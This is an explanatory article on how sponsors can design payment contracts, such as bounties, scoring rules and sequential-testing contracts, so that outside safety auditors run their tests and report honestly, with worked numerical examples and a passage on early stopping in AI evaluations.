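# Paying outside auditors for honest safety findings when they can stop testing early

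## What is the sponsor buying, and how can an early stop spoil it?

In an outside safety audit, a sponsor pays an auditor to find out whether a system has a particular flaw. The system may be a drug with a possible side effect, a piece of software, or an AI model that a company is about to release. The sponsor may or may not own the system. The auditor runs the tests and reports on them. The "state" is whether the flaw is present.

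The sponsor wants to know the system's state so that it can decide whether to release the system, repair it, or hold it back. But it usually cannot watch the auditor, who decides how many tests to run, sees the results first, and can stop whenever stopping suits it. A report that no flaw turned up may rest on a long search, a single test, or no tests at all, and the sponsor cannot tell which from the report.

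Two theories are relevant here. Sequential analysis, a branch of statistics, deals with when to stop collecting data. In its original form, it assumes that one person runs the tests and bears the consequences of the decision. Contract theory, a branch of economics, deals with how to pay someone whose work the payer cannot see.

### The order of moves

Gerardi and Maestri (2012), in *A principal–agent model of sequential testing*, describe a pharmaceutical company that hires a team of scientists to look for a side-effect. The company may have no means of checking that the scientists really perform the tests, and the scientists could save themselves the expense and announce whatever they liked. Put in terms of an audit, the moves in their model come in this order:

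1. The sponsor offers a contract that fixes the largest number of tests and every payment, and commits itself to it.
2. The auditor accepts or declines.
3. In each period the auditor decides whether to run a test, sees the result if it ran one, and tells the sponsor whether it has found the flaw.
4. The audit ends when the auditor reports the flaw or when the agreed number of tests runs out.
5. The sponsor decides what to do with the system.
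6. The state comes to light, and the sponsor pays what the contract promises.

A finding is a test result that shows the flaw is present. A clean report states that the auditor ran the agreed tests and found no flaw. The contract can pay differently for reports that prove right and reports that prove wrong, because it eventually becomes clear whether the flaw is present. That is a strong assumption, since a drug's side effect tends to become evident after the drug has been on the market for some time, but other flaws may stay hidden for good.

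The sponsor cannot see whether the auditor ran a test, and economists call the problem created by this hidden effort moral hazard. The popular account of the Nobel Prize (2016) in economics traces moral hazard in insurance to a conflict of interests combined with actions that nobody can fully observe. Full insurance would do no harm if people were equally careful with and without it, and insurers could refuse to cover losses caused by carelessness if they could see every careless act. An audit meets both conditions for moral hazard. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the general case, in which one party enjoys the rewards of the work while the other bears its cost. If the sponsor could see each test, it would simply pay what the test cost. In Gerardi and Maestri's model the results are hidden as well, so the auditor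 can also run a test and lie about what it showed.

The sponsor influences the auditor through the payment rule. A rule is incentive-compatible if no alternative, such as skipping a test, inventing a result or withholding a finding, is better for the auditor than testing and reporting as agreed. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the notion in 1972, according to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007).

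Fines would make such rules easy to write. Most of the models rule out fines by assuming limited liability, which means the sponsor can pay the auditor nothing but cannot make the auditor pay. Dütting and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that it excludes trivial and unrealistic solutions. It also makes honest work more expensive, because the sponsor has to use rewards rather than fines, and a reward large enough to make the auditor work often exceeds what the work costs. The auditor's rent is the amount it expects to earn above the cost of its tests.

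### Three tests for one flaw

A small numerical example of Gerardi and Maestri's model shows most of what can go wrong. There is a flaw with probability 1/2. Each test costs the auditor 1 and, if there is a flaw, catches it with probability 1/2. Tests never give false alarms. The auditor can run at most three tests, and money later is worth as much as money now (no discounting).

Imagine sixteen systems of this kind, eight with the flaw and eight without. The first test catches four of the flawed systems. Of the twelve systems with a clean result, four have the flaw, so the probability of a flaw after one clean test is 1/3. The second test catches two more, leaving two flawed systems among ten, and the probability falls to 1/5. The third test catches one more, leaving one flawed system among nine, and the probability falls to 1/9.

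The same numbers come out of Bayes' rule. If the flaw is present at the outset with probability p, and a test catches it with probability a, then after n clean tests the probability of a flaw is

p(1 − a)ⁿ / [p(1 − a)ⁿ + 1 − p],

which for p = a = 1/2 comes to 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). The values for no, one, two and three clean tests are 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9.

With three tests, then, the sponsor buys either a finding or a fall in the probability of a flaw from one in two to one in nine, but only if the auditor runs the tests. Gerardi and Maestri point out that when an auditor secretly skips a test and reports a clean result, the sponsor's beliefs differ from the auditor's, because the sponsor updates on a result that carries no information. If the auditor skips all three, the sponsor releases a system that still has a one in two chance of having the flaw, thinking the chance is one in nine.

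### Why simple pay fails

The most obvious arrangement is a fee per test. Suppose the sponsor pays 2 for every test the auditor claims to have run. An auditor that invents three clean tests collects 6 and spends nothing. An honest auditor spends 1 on each test and loses the remaining fees if it finds the flaw early, because the audit then ends. Its expected profit is about 2.4. Raising the fee does not help, because the auditor also collects it for invented tests.

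The sponsor might instead pay for the certificate, say 10 for a clean report and nothing otherwise. An auditor that skips the tests and reports no flaw is sure to get 10. One that runs the tests and reports truthfully issues a clean report nine times in sixteen, so it earns 5.6 on average and spends an average of 2.4 on testing. Testing can therefore only lose the auditor money, and an auditor that did find the flaw would earn the most by hiding it.

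If the sponsor pays a bounty for a reported flaw on the auditor's word alone, the auditor will report one on the first day. A more careful sponsor waits until it is known whether the flaw exists and pays only if it does. This is better, but the auditor can still do what Gerardi and Maestri call guessing, which is to announce the flaw without running any tests. With a bounty of 10, a guess earns 5 on average. Three honest tests uncover the flaw with probability 7/16, so they earn about 4.4 on average, or 2 after the cost of testing. No bounty is large enough to make honest testing the better choice, because a guess is right half the time, while testing earns the bounty less often and has a cost. Gerardi and Maestri's contracts deal with guessing by also rewarding clean reports that prove right.

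The sponsor can prevent guessing by requiring the auditor to prove its finding before the sponsor pays, for instance by handing over an input that makes the fault appear whenever the sponsor tries it. The bounty must also be large enough to keep the auditor testing. The first test has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of producing a finding, so a bounty of 4 just covers its cost of 1. After one clean test, the chance falls to 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the auditor needs a bounty of at least 6 to continue. After two clean tests, the chance is 1/10 and the auditor needs at least 10. At exactly these figures, the auditor is indifferent between running the last test and stopping. Dütting and colleagues follow the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the other side prefers, and they note that a slight change in the terms would make the agent strictly prefer that choice.

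| Bounty on a proven finding | Clean tests before the auditor gives up | Chance of catching a present flaw | Expected payment | Expected cost of tests | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 7/8 | 4.375 | 2.375 | 2 |

A bounty below 4 buys no testing, and a bounty of 9 buys no more than a bounty of 6. The failure of a small bounty is easy to miss because the auditor makes a real effort but stops early and has nothing to report.

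The rent in the last row arises because the bounty that makes the third test worthwhile also pays out on findings from the first test, for which a bounty of 4 would have been enough. The sponsor could recover this money through fines or entry fees if they were allowed. For example, it could charge the auditor 2 at the start, leave the bounty at 10, and get the same three tests with no rent, but limited liability rules out the charge. The sponsor also can't simply pay less for early findings and more for late ones, because the auditor might then delay testing until the bounty rises.

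### Signing the contract and staying in it

The auditor must also want the job. Its outside option is what it gets by leaving, which could be work for another client or the proceeds of selling or publishing what it found. Gerardi and Maestri set the value of this option at zero for simplicity. With limited liability, the auditor then always accepts, because it can sign the contract and do no work without losing anything.

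Once the outside option is worth something, it matters when the auditor compares it with the contract. The initial participation constraint requires the contract to be worth at least as much as the outside option when the auditor signs. The interim participation constraint requires the same of the rest of the contract at every later moment, whatever the tests have shown. The rest of the contract is worth what the auditor expects to earn from then on, minus the cost of the tests still to run. This amount is the auditor's continuation value, and it does not count money already spent on tests.

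The bounty of 10 shows how far the two constraints can differ. After two clean tests, the last test brings in 10 × 1/10 = 1 on average and costs 1, so the continuation value is 0. After one clean test, the next brings in 10 × 1/6 on average and costs 1, and the test after that adds nothing, so the value is 2/3. At the start it is 2, the rent in the table. Now suppose another client offers work worth 1, which the auditor can take only by breaking off the audit. The auditor signs the sponsor's contract because 2 is more than 1. If the first test is clean, the rest of the contract is worth only 2/3, so the auditor leaves after one test, although the bounty would have been enough for all three without the other offer.

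*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan 2022) draws the same distinction for a regulator that depends on a drug company's trials. A participation constraint that applies only at the start is too weak when the company can quit. McClellan instead requires that, after any history of results, the company's continuation value be at least zero, its payoff from quitting. In this model, the regulator pays no money and can vary only the standard of evidence it demands for approval, and everyone sees the trial results. An auditor's freedom to quit is therefore a problem even when the auditor cannot fake tests or hide results.

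### When an early stop is the right one

None of this makes every early stop a failure. Testing costs money, and there comes a point at which the evidence is good enough.

The statistical theory of that point began with a complaint about weapons testing. During the Second World War, the US Navy's standard way to compare two projectile designs was to fix a number of paired firings in advance, perhaps 1,000, and count the wins. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts that Captain Garret L. Schuyler told the economist Allen Wallis this was wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly better. Wallis and Milton Friedman worked on the problem without fully solving it, then passed it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

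Wald's answer was to make the length of the experiment depend on its results. After each observation the experimenter accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or takes another observation. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) presents this as a rule for accumulating cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose, with the investigator setting the acceptable risks of error. The measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the flaw is present, divided by their probability if it is absent. The experimenter stops when the ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. In the three-test example, a finding sends the ratio to infinity, since a sound system never produces one, and each clean test halves it. After three clean tests the ratio is 1/8, which is also the chance that three tests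 miss a flaw when it is present, so a sponsor that accepts that risk has reason to stop there. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all tests with the same error rates, this kind needs the fewest observations on average.

How much error to accept depends on the cost of testing and the loss from mistakes. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* assigns a cost to each observation and a loss to each wrong decision. The best rule is then to keep testing while the probability that the hypothesis is true lies between two thresholds. When the cost of an observation doubles in the lecture's simulation, the decision-maker does best by taking fewer observations, even though it is then wrong more often.

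In the example, suppose that catching a flaw is worth 16 to the sponsor, and that the sponsor runs the tests itself. Another test is worth its cost if 16 × 1/2 × (the probability of a flaw) is at least 1, which means the probability must be at least 1/8. The probability is 1/2 before the first test and falls to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 after one, two and three clean tests. The sponsor should therefore stop after three clean tests, even if a fourth were possible.

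Evaluators of AI systems have begun to stop in this adaptive way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a software tool that repeatedly estimates a model's success rate during an evaluation. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool ends sampling when the credible interval, the range in which the true rate probably lies, is narrow enough, or when more data no longer narrows it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tried the tool in nine settings of about 2,000 planned trials each, running all the trials and recording where the tool would have stopped. The tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the scores from the shortened runs differed from the full scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

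Such methods are weakest on rare events, which may be exactly what a safety audit is looking for. If a model carries out a dangerous task once in a few hundred attempts and fails in all the early ones, the result looks like a precise estimate of zero. To guard against this, when estimated success falls below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, which makes the evaluation run longer. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, since the lowest success rate among them was about 5%, though Pilditch tested it separately. The headline savings are therefore a poor guide to what a search for rare events could save.

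The tool also records the reason for every stop, so an evaluator can show afterwards that it followed the rule. But the tool is meant for an evaluator that wants a good estimate at the lowest cost. An outside auditor weighs its own costs and rewards, so its best point to stop may differ from the sponsor's.

In Wald's problem, the statistician both pays for the research and makes the decision. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, give these roles to separate players, as when a drug company runs the trials and a regulator rules on approval. The company then gives up on research too early from the regulator's point of view, because it alone pays for information that also benefits the regulator. The analogy to auditing is loose, since the company profits from approval and an auditor working for a bounty profits from bad news, but in both cases one party pays for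 information that also benefits another.

With a bounty of 4, the auditor in the example stops after one clean test because another would lose it money. The probability of a flaw is still 1/3, and the sponsor, to whom catching the flaw is worth 16, would want two more tests. The sponsor can get all three tests by raising the bounty to 10, but it does better with a bounty of 6. After paying the bounty, it expects to gain 3 with a bounty of 4, 3.75 with a bounty of 6, and only about 2.6 with a bounty of 10. The third test uncovers the flaw in one audit out of sixteen, so it is worth 1 to the sponsor on average. Running it costs about 0.6 on average, but raising the bounty from 6 to 10 to get it adds more than 2 to the sponsor's expected bill. Gerardi and Maestri prove for their own model that the best number of tests for the sponsor to buy is never larger, and may be smaller, than the number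 it would choose if it could see the auditor work.

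## How can pay make an auditor run one test and report it honestly?

Simple fees and bounties reward invented reports. The sponsor can instead ask the auditor how likely the flaw is, wait until it is known whether the flaw exists, and pay according to how accurate the answer was. Suppose for now that the auditor is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average earnings.

### Paying for an honest probability

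A scoring rule sets a payment from a stated probability and the later outcome. Let q be the auditor's real belief that the flaw is present and r the probability it reports. The rule pays S(r, 1) if the flaw proves present and S(r, 0) if it proves absent, so the auditor expects

qS(r, 1) + (1 − q)S(r, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every q, this average is highest at r = q. It is strictly proper if every other report earns a lower average. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) traces the subject to Brier's 1950 work on grading weather forecasts.

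The quadratic rule pays 1 minus the squared error of the report, which is 1 − (1 − r)² if the flaw is present and 1 − r² if it is absent. The auditor's expected payment is then

1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = q and otherwise lowers the expected payment by the square of the misstatement, r − q. Reporting honestly is therefore the auditor's single best choice. In the running example, an auditor that has seen one clean test believes the flaw has probability 1/3. It expects a payment of 7/9 if it reports 1/3 and 3/4 if it reports 1/2. The difference is 1/36, the square of the 1/6 misstatement.

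The logarithmic rule bases pay on the logarithm of the probability that the auditor gave to the actual outcome. In one common scaling, it pays 1 + log₂ r if the flaw is present and 1 + log₂(1 − r) if it is absent. Setting the derivative of the expected payment to zero gives q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r), which again means r = q. The rule pays 1 for a correct report made with certainty and 0 for a report of 1/2. If the auditor gave the actual outcome a probability below 1/2, the auditor owes a fine. The fine grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so an auditor with limited liability could not sign such a contract.

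### Honesty without effort

A proper rule makes the auditor report what it believes, but the auditor may have little evidence for that belief. An auditor that runs no test can truthfully report its prior probability of 1/2.

Suppose the sponsor in the example uses the quadratic rule with a top payment of 4. An auditor that skips the test reports 1/2 and gets 4 × 3/4 = 3 for certain. If it runs the test, it has a 1/4 chance of finding a flaw, and otherwise its belief that there is a flaw falls to 1/3. Its expected payment is then 4 × 5/6, or about 3.33. The test costs 1 but raises the expected payment by only about 0.33, so the auditor skips it and honestly reports 1/2.

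Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, studied how to pay a forecaster both to gather information and to report it honestly. The forecaster estimates the average of an uncertain quantity and can buy extra precision at a constant price per unit. The planner who pays the forecaster can verify neither the price nor the precision, and wants honest reports at the lowest total of forecasting losses and payments. Li and Libgober know of no earlier work on scoring rules that studies how to pay for acquiring information as well as for revealing it. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Buying Opinions*, name Osband, Lambert (1986), and Demski and Sappington (1987) as pioneers in the broader study of hired experts.

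Osband's best rule was quadratic, but Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, attribute this to extra restrictions Osband placed on the rules. They remove those restrictions and keep only a floor of zero and a cap on every payment. They aim to maximize the gain from learning, which is how much more the auditor expects to earn with the test than without it. Without a cap there would be no maximum, because the sponsor could always strengthen the incentive by scaling up every payment.

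The sponsor loses nothing by considering only proper rules. If some other rule led the auditor to shade its report in a predictable way, the sponsor could write a new rule that pays each honest report what the best shaded report earned under the old one. The auditor would then earn the same payments and have the same reason to test. This is a case of the revelation principle.

### The strongest incentive for one test

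The gain from learning can be seen on a graph of the auditor's expected pay from honest reporting (vertical axis) against its belief (horizontal axis). Under any proper rule this curve is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. A test moves the auditor's belief from the prior to one of several possible values, so the gain is the average height of the curve at those values minus its height at the prior. For the quadratic rule, the gain equals the variance of the belief after the test, which is 1/12 in the example.

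The gain is large when the curve is low at the prior and high everywhere else. The convex curve that does this best is a V, made of two straight lines that meet at the prior. Li and colleagues prove that a V-shaped rule is optimal whenever the report concerns a single number, and that the sponsor can construct it from the prior alone, without knowing how informative the test is.

With a prior of 1/2, the V corresponds to a contract in which the sponsor pays a fixed sum if the auditor names the right state and nothing if it names the wrong one. In the example, the gain from testing is a quarter of that sum, so a test that costs 1 requires a payment of 4. The quadratic rule would need a top payment of 12 and would leave the auditor with an expected 9 after paying for the test.

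Under the V-shaped contract, the sponsor pays 4 for a correct report, whether it reports a flaw or a clean system, and 0 otherwise. An auditor that runs the test is correct on twelve of the sixteen systems in the example: the four whose flaw it finds and the eight that have none.

| What the auditor does | Chance of being right | Expected payment | Cost | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports the result | 3/4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
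| Reports a flaw without testing | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reports no flaw without testing | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The three options have the same expected payoff, and by the usual convention the auditor then chooses to test. After the test, it has no reason to lie. If it finds a flaw, it is certain to earn 4 by reporting it. If it finds nothing, it expects to earn 8/3 from a clean report and 4/3 from claiming a flaw.

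Any contract that respects limited liability must leave the auditor a rent of at least 2. Testing and inventing a clean report lead to different reports only when the test finds the flaw, which happens one time in four. The contract must therefore pay at least 4 for a correct report of a flaw to cover the test's cost of 1. But an auditor that announces a flaw without testing would then collect at least 4 half the time, or 2 on average. An auditor that tests must keep at least that much after the cost of the test, or it would guess instead. Paying for wrong reports would only make guessing more attractive.

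The sponsor pays this rent because it cannot check the report at once. With the bounty of 4 on a proven finding, the expected payment for the same test was 1, compared with 3 here. If catching the flaw is worth 16 to the sponsor, the test gains it 4 on average, so after paying the auditor it keeps 1 here, instead of the 3 it would keep with the bounty.

Fines would remove the auditor's rent. Suppose the auditor receives 2 if it is right and pays 2 if it is wrong. A guess then earns nothing on average, while a test earns 1 on average and costs 1. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove a much more general version of this result, in which the auditor can choose any way of learning about the state. If the auditor is risk-neutral and the sponsor can impose large enough fines, the sponsor can obtain any information for what it would pay if it could watch the work. Even under limited liability, the sponsor can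 induce the auditor to gather the information and report it honestly.

The same argument works for other numbers. If the flaw has probability p and a test costing c catches it with probability a, the cheapest contract pays c/(ap) for a correct report of a flaw and c/(a(1 − p)) for a correct clean report. Testing and either guess then all earn c/a on average, after the cost of the test. This rent depends on the test's cost and power, not on how common the flaw is. If one system in a hundred had the flaw and the test were unchanged, the sponsor would pay 200 for a correct report of a flaw and about 2.02 for a correct clean report, and the rent would still be 2.

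### When the sponsor knows less about the auditor

The contract relies on exact figures for the prior and the cost, with no margin for error. If the flaw in the example has probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, a clean report made without testing earns 2.4, while testing earns 2.2, so the auditor skips the test. If the probability is above one half, announcing a flaw becomes the better guess. The sponsor can add a margin by raising the payments from 4 to 5. Testing then remains the best choice for any prior between 0.4 and about 0.53, but the rent at a prior of 1/2 rises to 2.75. More generally, Li and colleagues show that if the sponsor misjudges the prior, the gain from learning, measured as a share of the cap, falls by at most three times the error.

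Not knowing the auditor's cost is a smaller problem. The V-shaped contract gives the largest possible gain from testing for a given cap, so the widest range of auditors will choose to test. With payments of 6, any auditor whose test costs up to 1.5 will run it. The sponsor overpays auditors with lower costs, and one whose test costs 1 keeps 3.5.

A sponsor that commissions many audits could learn the right terms from experience. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for a sponsor that does not initially know the agent's costs or how informative its work is. Over T rounds, the sponsor's total loss compared with the best payment rule grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, so the average loss per round halves when the number of rounds grows eightfold. But the algorithm assumes that the sponsor can see which level of effort the agent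 chose and that the agent considers only the current round. An auditor that works unseen and expects repeat business could hold back in early rounds to make its work look expensive.

The sponsor may also not know the prior well enough to place the point of the V. The quadratic rule can be used without that knowledge, but it can be very weak. Li and colleagues show that when the best rule's gain is a share g of the cap, the quadratic rule's gain may be as little as g² of the cap. If g = 1/100 and the test costs 1, the best rule needs a cap of 100, while the quadratic rule might need 10,000. Any other rule designed without knowing the prior has the same problem, because its worst-case gain is at most 32g² of the cap.

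*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) considers a sponsor who knows only a set of ways the auditor's belief might move and wants the largest gain in the worst of them. When the set contains a single possibility, the best pay curve is again a V. The familiar quadratic and logarithmic rules are best when the auditor already has a great deal of data and each further observation moves its belief only slightly. The gain from an observation is then about half the curvature of the pay curve times the variance of the change in belief.

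Suppose the sponsor knows only a lower limit on that variance, and the limit is the same at every belief. The worst case is then where the curve bends least, so the best curve has the same curvature everywhere. Chen and Yu prove that the quadratic rule is the only smooth rule that is optimal in this case.

The logarithmic rule is best when the auditor learns by tossing a coin of unknown bias and has to predict a later toss. One more toss moves a belief near 0.5 far more than one near 0 or 1. The variance of the change is about thirteen times as large at 0.5 as at 0.98. The logarithmic rule's curve bends more sharply near 0 and 1, exactly enough to make one more toss equally rewarding at every belief. With more than two possible outcomes, Chen and Yu show that the logarithmic rule beats every rule whose curve stays smooth up to the edges, including the quadratic rule.

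We can conclude little from these results about an audit like the one in the example, where a single finding moves the auditor's belief from 1/2 to certainty. Chen and Yu also limit only the average payment for an honest report, so their rules can include fines. Their V-shaped rule for a prior of 1/2 pays 1 for a right answer and imposes a fine of 1 for a wrong one, and limited liability forbids that fine.

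### Risk, budgets and the truth

Risk aversion can lead people to misreport even under a scoring rule that rewards honesty on average. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, consider an analyst who faces the quadratic rule with a top payment of 100 and believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5.

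The contract that pays 4 or 0 does not have this weakness. It has only two possible payments, so the auditor's report affects only its chance of getting the larger one, and every auditor prefers a better chance. Liu and Saona prove that, apart from rules that ignore the report and some variations for reports of complete certainty, this is the only kind of rule that stays proper at every degree of risk aversion. They use a standard model in which the auditor's attitude to a gamble does not depend on its wealth. But the report reveals only which state the auditor thinks more likely. A sponsor that needs an exact probability can pay through a lottery in which the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. Liu and Saona credit this approach to Lambert (2011).

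An auditor that would report honestly may still choose not to run the test. Liu and Saona work through a case with the same odds as the example, where the auditor is right half the time without information and three quarters of the time with it. With payments of 4 or 0, a risk-neutral auditor will bear a cost of up to 1. An auditor that values an even chance of 4 or 0 at 1.66 will bear slightly more, about 1.05, because the test also makes its income safer. But one that values the same gamble at only 0.55 will bear no more than about 0.54, so it would refuse the test in the example. In this case, the sponsor must therefore pay more if the auditor strongly dislikes risk, but not if the dislike is modest.

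A limited budget matters most when the test is weak or the flaw is rare. In the example, a sponsor that can never pay more than 3 cannot get the auditor to run the test, since the largest possible gain is 3/4. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) gives the smallest workable cap on pay for a test that settles the question with some probability and otherwise reveals nothing. When both states are equally likely, the cap is twice the test's cost divided by that probability, so a test with a one in ten chance of settling the question requires a cap of twenty times its cost. For the flaw found in one system in a hundred, the sponsor expects to pay 3 but must be able to pay 200.

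Every contract in this section also requires the true state to become known. If the sponsor has no source of information except the auditor, Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation hopeless, because payment then can't depend on whether a report is good or invented. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) studies a sponsor that can't base payment on the true state but can base it on the result of its own experiment.

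## How must the pay change when testing takes many steps?

Under a contract that pays 4 for any correct report, the auditor runs only one test. After a clean result, the probability of a flaw is 1/3, and a second test would raise the auditor's chance of being right from 2/3 to 5/6. That improvement is worth about 0.67 to the auditor, but the test costs 1, so the auditor stops and reports that there is no flaw.

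A longer audit therefore needs larger payments. It also gives the auditor new ways to cheat. The auditor can run only some of the tests, or find the flaw early and hold it back until the pay improves.

### A contract for a series of tests

Gerardi and Maestri work out the cheapest contract that gets an auditor to run a fixed number of tests and report honestly after each one. Their tests are for finding evidence of a "good state", which in an audit means that the flaw is present.

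The sponsor and the auditor start with the same belief, p₀, that the flaw is present. The auditor can run one test per period, up to k tests. Each test costs c and detects the flaw, if present, with probability a. No test gives a false alarm. After n clean tests, the probability that the flaw is present is pₙ. Both parties are risk-neutral and value a payment one period from now at δ times the same payment today, so δ = 1 means no discounting.

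The sponsor pays in only two cases. It pays bₙ if the auditor reports the flaw after n clean reports and the flaw proves to be present, and w if the auditor reports k clean tests and the flaw proves to be absent. An honest auditor loses nothing by going unpaid for false reports of a flaw, because it never makes them. Its clean report can still turn out wrong, because all k tests may miss the flaw, but paying in that case would also reward an auditor that had skipped the tests.

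In every period the auditor can test or not, and can report either result, so the number of possible schemes grows quickly with the length of the audit. Gerardi and Maestri prove that three conditions are enough to rule them all out. Let Vₙ(q) be the auditor's expected future earnings, net of test costs, if it has made n clean reports, believes the flaw has probability q, and honestly runs all the remaining tests.

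- No guessing at the start: V₀(p₀) ≥ p₀b₀. Honest testing must earn at least as much as announcing the flaw in the first period without a test.
- No skipped test: Vₙ(pₙ) ≥ δVₙ₊₁(pₙ) for every n. The belief on the right is still pₙ because a skipped test teaches the auditor nothing. For the last test, the right-hand side is simply the expected payment for a clean report.
- No delayed report: bₙ ≥ δbₙ₊₁. A finding must be worth at least as much today as it will be next period.

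In the running example, the cheapest contract pays 10 for a correct finding at any date and 6 for a clean report that proves right. Lower payments would give the auditor a reason to misreport or to skip a test. If the sponsor cut the clean payment from 6 to 5, the auditor would earn 4.5 on average by testing honestly and 5 by announcing the flaw at once. If the sponsor cut the payment for a finding from 10 to 9, the auditor would skip the last test, which has a one in ten chance of success and so would bring in 0.9 on average but cost 1. If the sponsor paid 4, 6 and 10 for findings on successive tests, just enough to cover the cost of each test taken alone, an auditor that found the flaw on the first test would report two clean results and then collect 10.

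The auditor also gains nothing from other kinds of dishonesty, though this is less obvious. It might run a test and announce the flaw despite a clean result, but it could have made the same announcement without paying for the test. It might guess later instead of at the start, but the value of a correct finding never rises over time, so a later guess is no better than an early one. The remaining case is an auditor that skips several tests and reports them all as clean. After skipping one test, this auditor thinks the flaw is more likely than an honest auditor would at the same date, because it has not seen the clean result that would have lowered its belief. The next test is therefore worth more to it, so if skipping one test brings no gain, skipping a second loses money.

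### What the payments come to

Gerardi and Maestri's formulas for the two payments are

bₙ = c/(apₙ) + c[δ(1/pₙ₊₁ − 1) + δ²(1/pₙ₊₂ − 1) + … + δᵏ⁻¹⁻ⁿ(1/pₖ₋₁ − 1)]

and

w = c/[a(1 − p₀)δᵏ⁻¹] + c(1 + 1/δ + … + 1/δᵏ⁻²).

For the last test the square bracket is empty, and with only one test the second part of w drops out. Without discounting, the formulas shrink to

bₙ = c/(apₖ₋₁) and w = c/[a(1 − p₀)] + (k − 1)c.

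The payment for a finding is then the same at every date, and is just enough to make the last test worth running. In the example, the flaw has probability 1/5 before the last test, so the payment is 1/(1/2 × 1/5) = 10. The clean payment is 4 + 2 = 6. The no-guessing condition gives the same figure. A guess earns 10 × 1/2 = 5, while honest testing earns 4.375 from findings and costs 2.375, for a net of 2. The clean payment must therefore add 3 on average, and because the auditor collects it half the time, it must be 6.

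The table compares the auditor's options under this contract.

| What the auditor does | Expected payment | Expected cost | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all three tests and reports honestly | 7.375 | 2.375 | 5 |
| Announces the flaw without testing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Skips one test, otherwise honest | 6.75 | 1.75 | 5 |
| Skips two tests, otherwise honest | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Runs one test and announces the flaw whatever it shows | 5 | 1 | 4 |
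| Skips all three tests and reports no flaw | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The ties in the top three rows are typical of the cheapest contract. In the 2009 version of their paper, Gerardi and Maestri stress that the auditor is indifferent in every period between running the test and sending an uninformative report that keeps the audit going. A sponsor that doesn't want to rely on the auditor choosing honest testing when payoffs are tied can pay 11 and 7. Honest testing then earns the auditor 5.94, compared with 5.88 for skipping one test and 5.5 for guessing.

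With discounting, the payments for a finding rise over time but their present value falls. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the sponsor in the example pays 9.04, 9.60 or 10 for a finding on the first, second or third test, and 7.05 for a correct clean report. In first-period money, the payments for a finding are worth 9.04, 8.64 and 8.10. The later payments must be larger because the auditor has become more pessimistic about finding anything, but an auditor that already has a finding still does best to report it at once.

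### What the sponsor pays for not seeing

The auditor's rent of 5 has two sources. If the auditor could prove its findings, it could not guess, and the sponsor would not need the clean payment. The sponsor would need only the bounty of 10 from the earlier example, which gives the auditor a rent of 2. The other 3 is the expected clean payment, 6 × 1/2, which the sponsor pays because it cannot see the results.

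For any number of tests, and without discounting, the part of the rent that remains when findings are provable is

c(1 − p₀) × the sum, for n from 1 to k − 1, of [1/(1 − a)ⁿ − 1],

and the part due to hidden results is c/a + c(1 − p₀)(k − 1). In the example these are ½(1 + 3) = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3. The shorthand that Gerardi and Maestri print for the first amount agrees with this subtraction for two tests, but for three it gives 1 instead of 2.

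The extra 3 arises only because the sponsor can see neither the tests nor their results. If the sponsor could watch the tests but not see the results, it would simply pay the cost of the tests, and the auditor would have no reason to lie.

The rent of 2 comes from the auditor's option to wait. An auditor that skips the first test stays more optimistic than an honest one, so it expects more from later bounties, and the sponsor has to raise the early bounty until skipping no longer pays. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, finds the same effect in a benchmark for research projects where everyone sees the findings. In that benchmark, early bonuses must more than cover the cost of the work, and without discounting, bonuses are the same in every period.

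A long audit costs more when the flaw is rare, although a single test does not. If one system in a hundred has the flaw, an audit with three tests requires a payment of 794 for a correct finding and about 4.02 for a correct clean report. The rent is 7.94, compared with 5 when half the systems have the flaw.

### Why all the money comes at the end

Gerardi and Maestri also show that the cheapest contract pays nothing until the audit is over and the truth is known. An auditor would keep a progress payment even if the final report turned out to be wrong, so the sponsor does better to wait. The delay itself costs neither side anything if the payment earns interest, because the sponsor and the auditor discount the future equally and neither minds risk.

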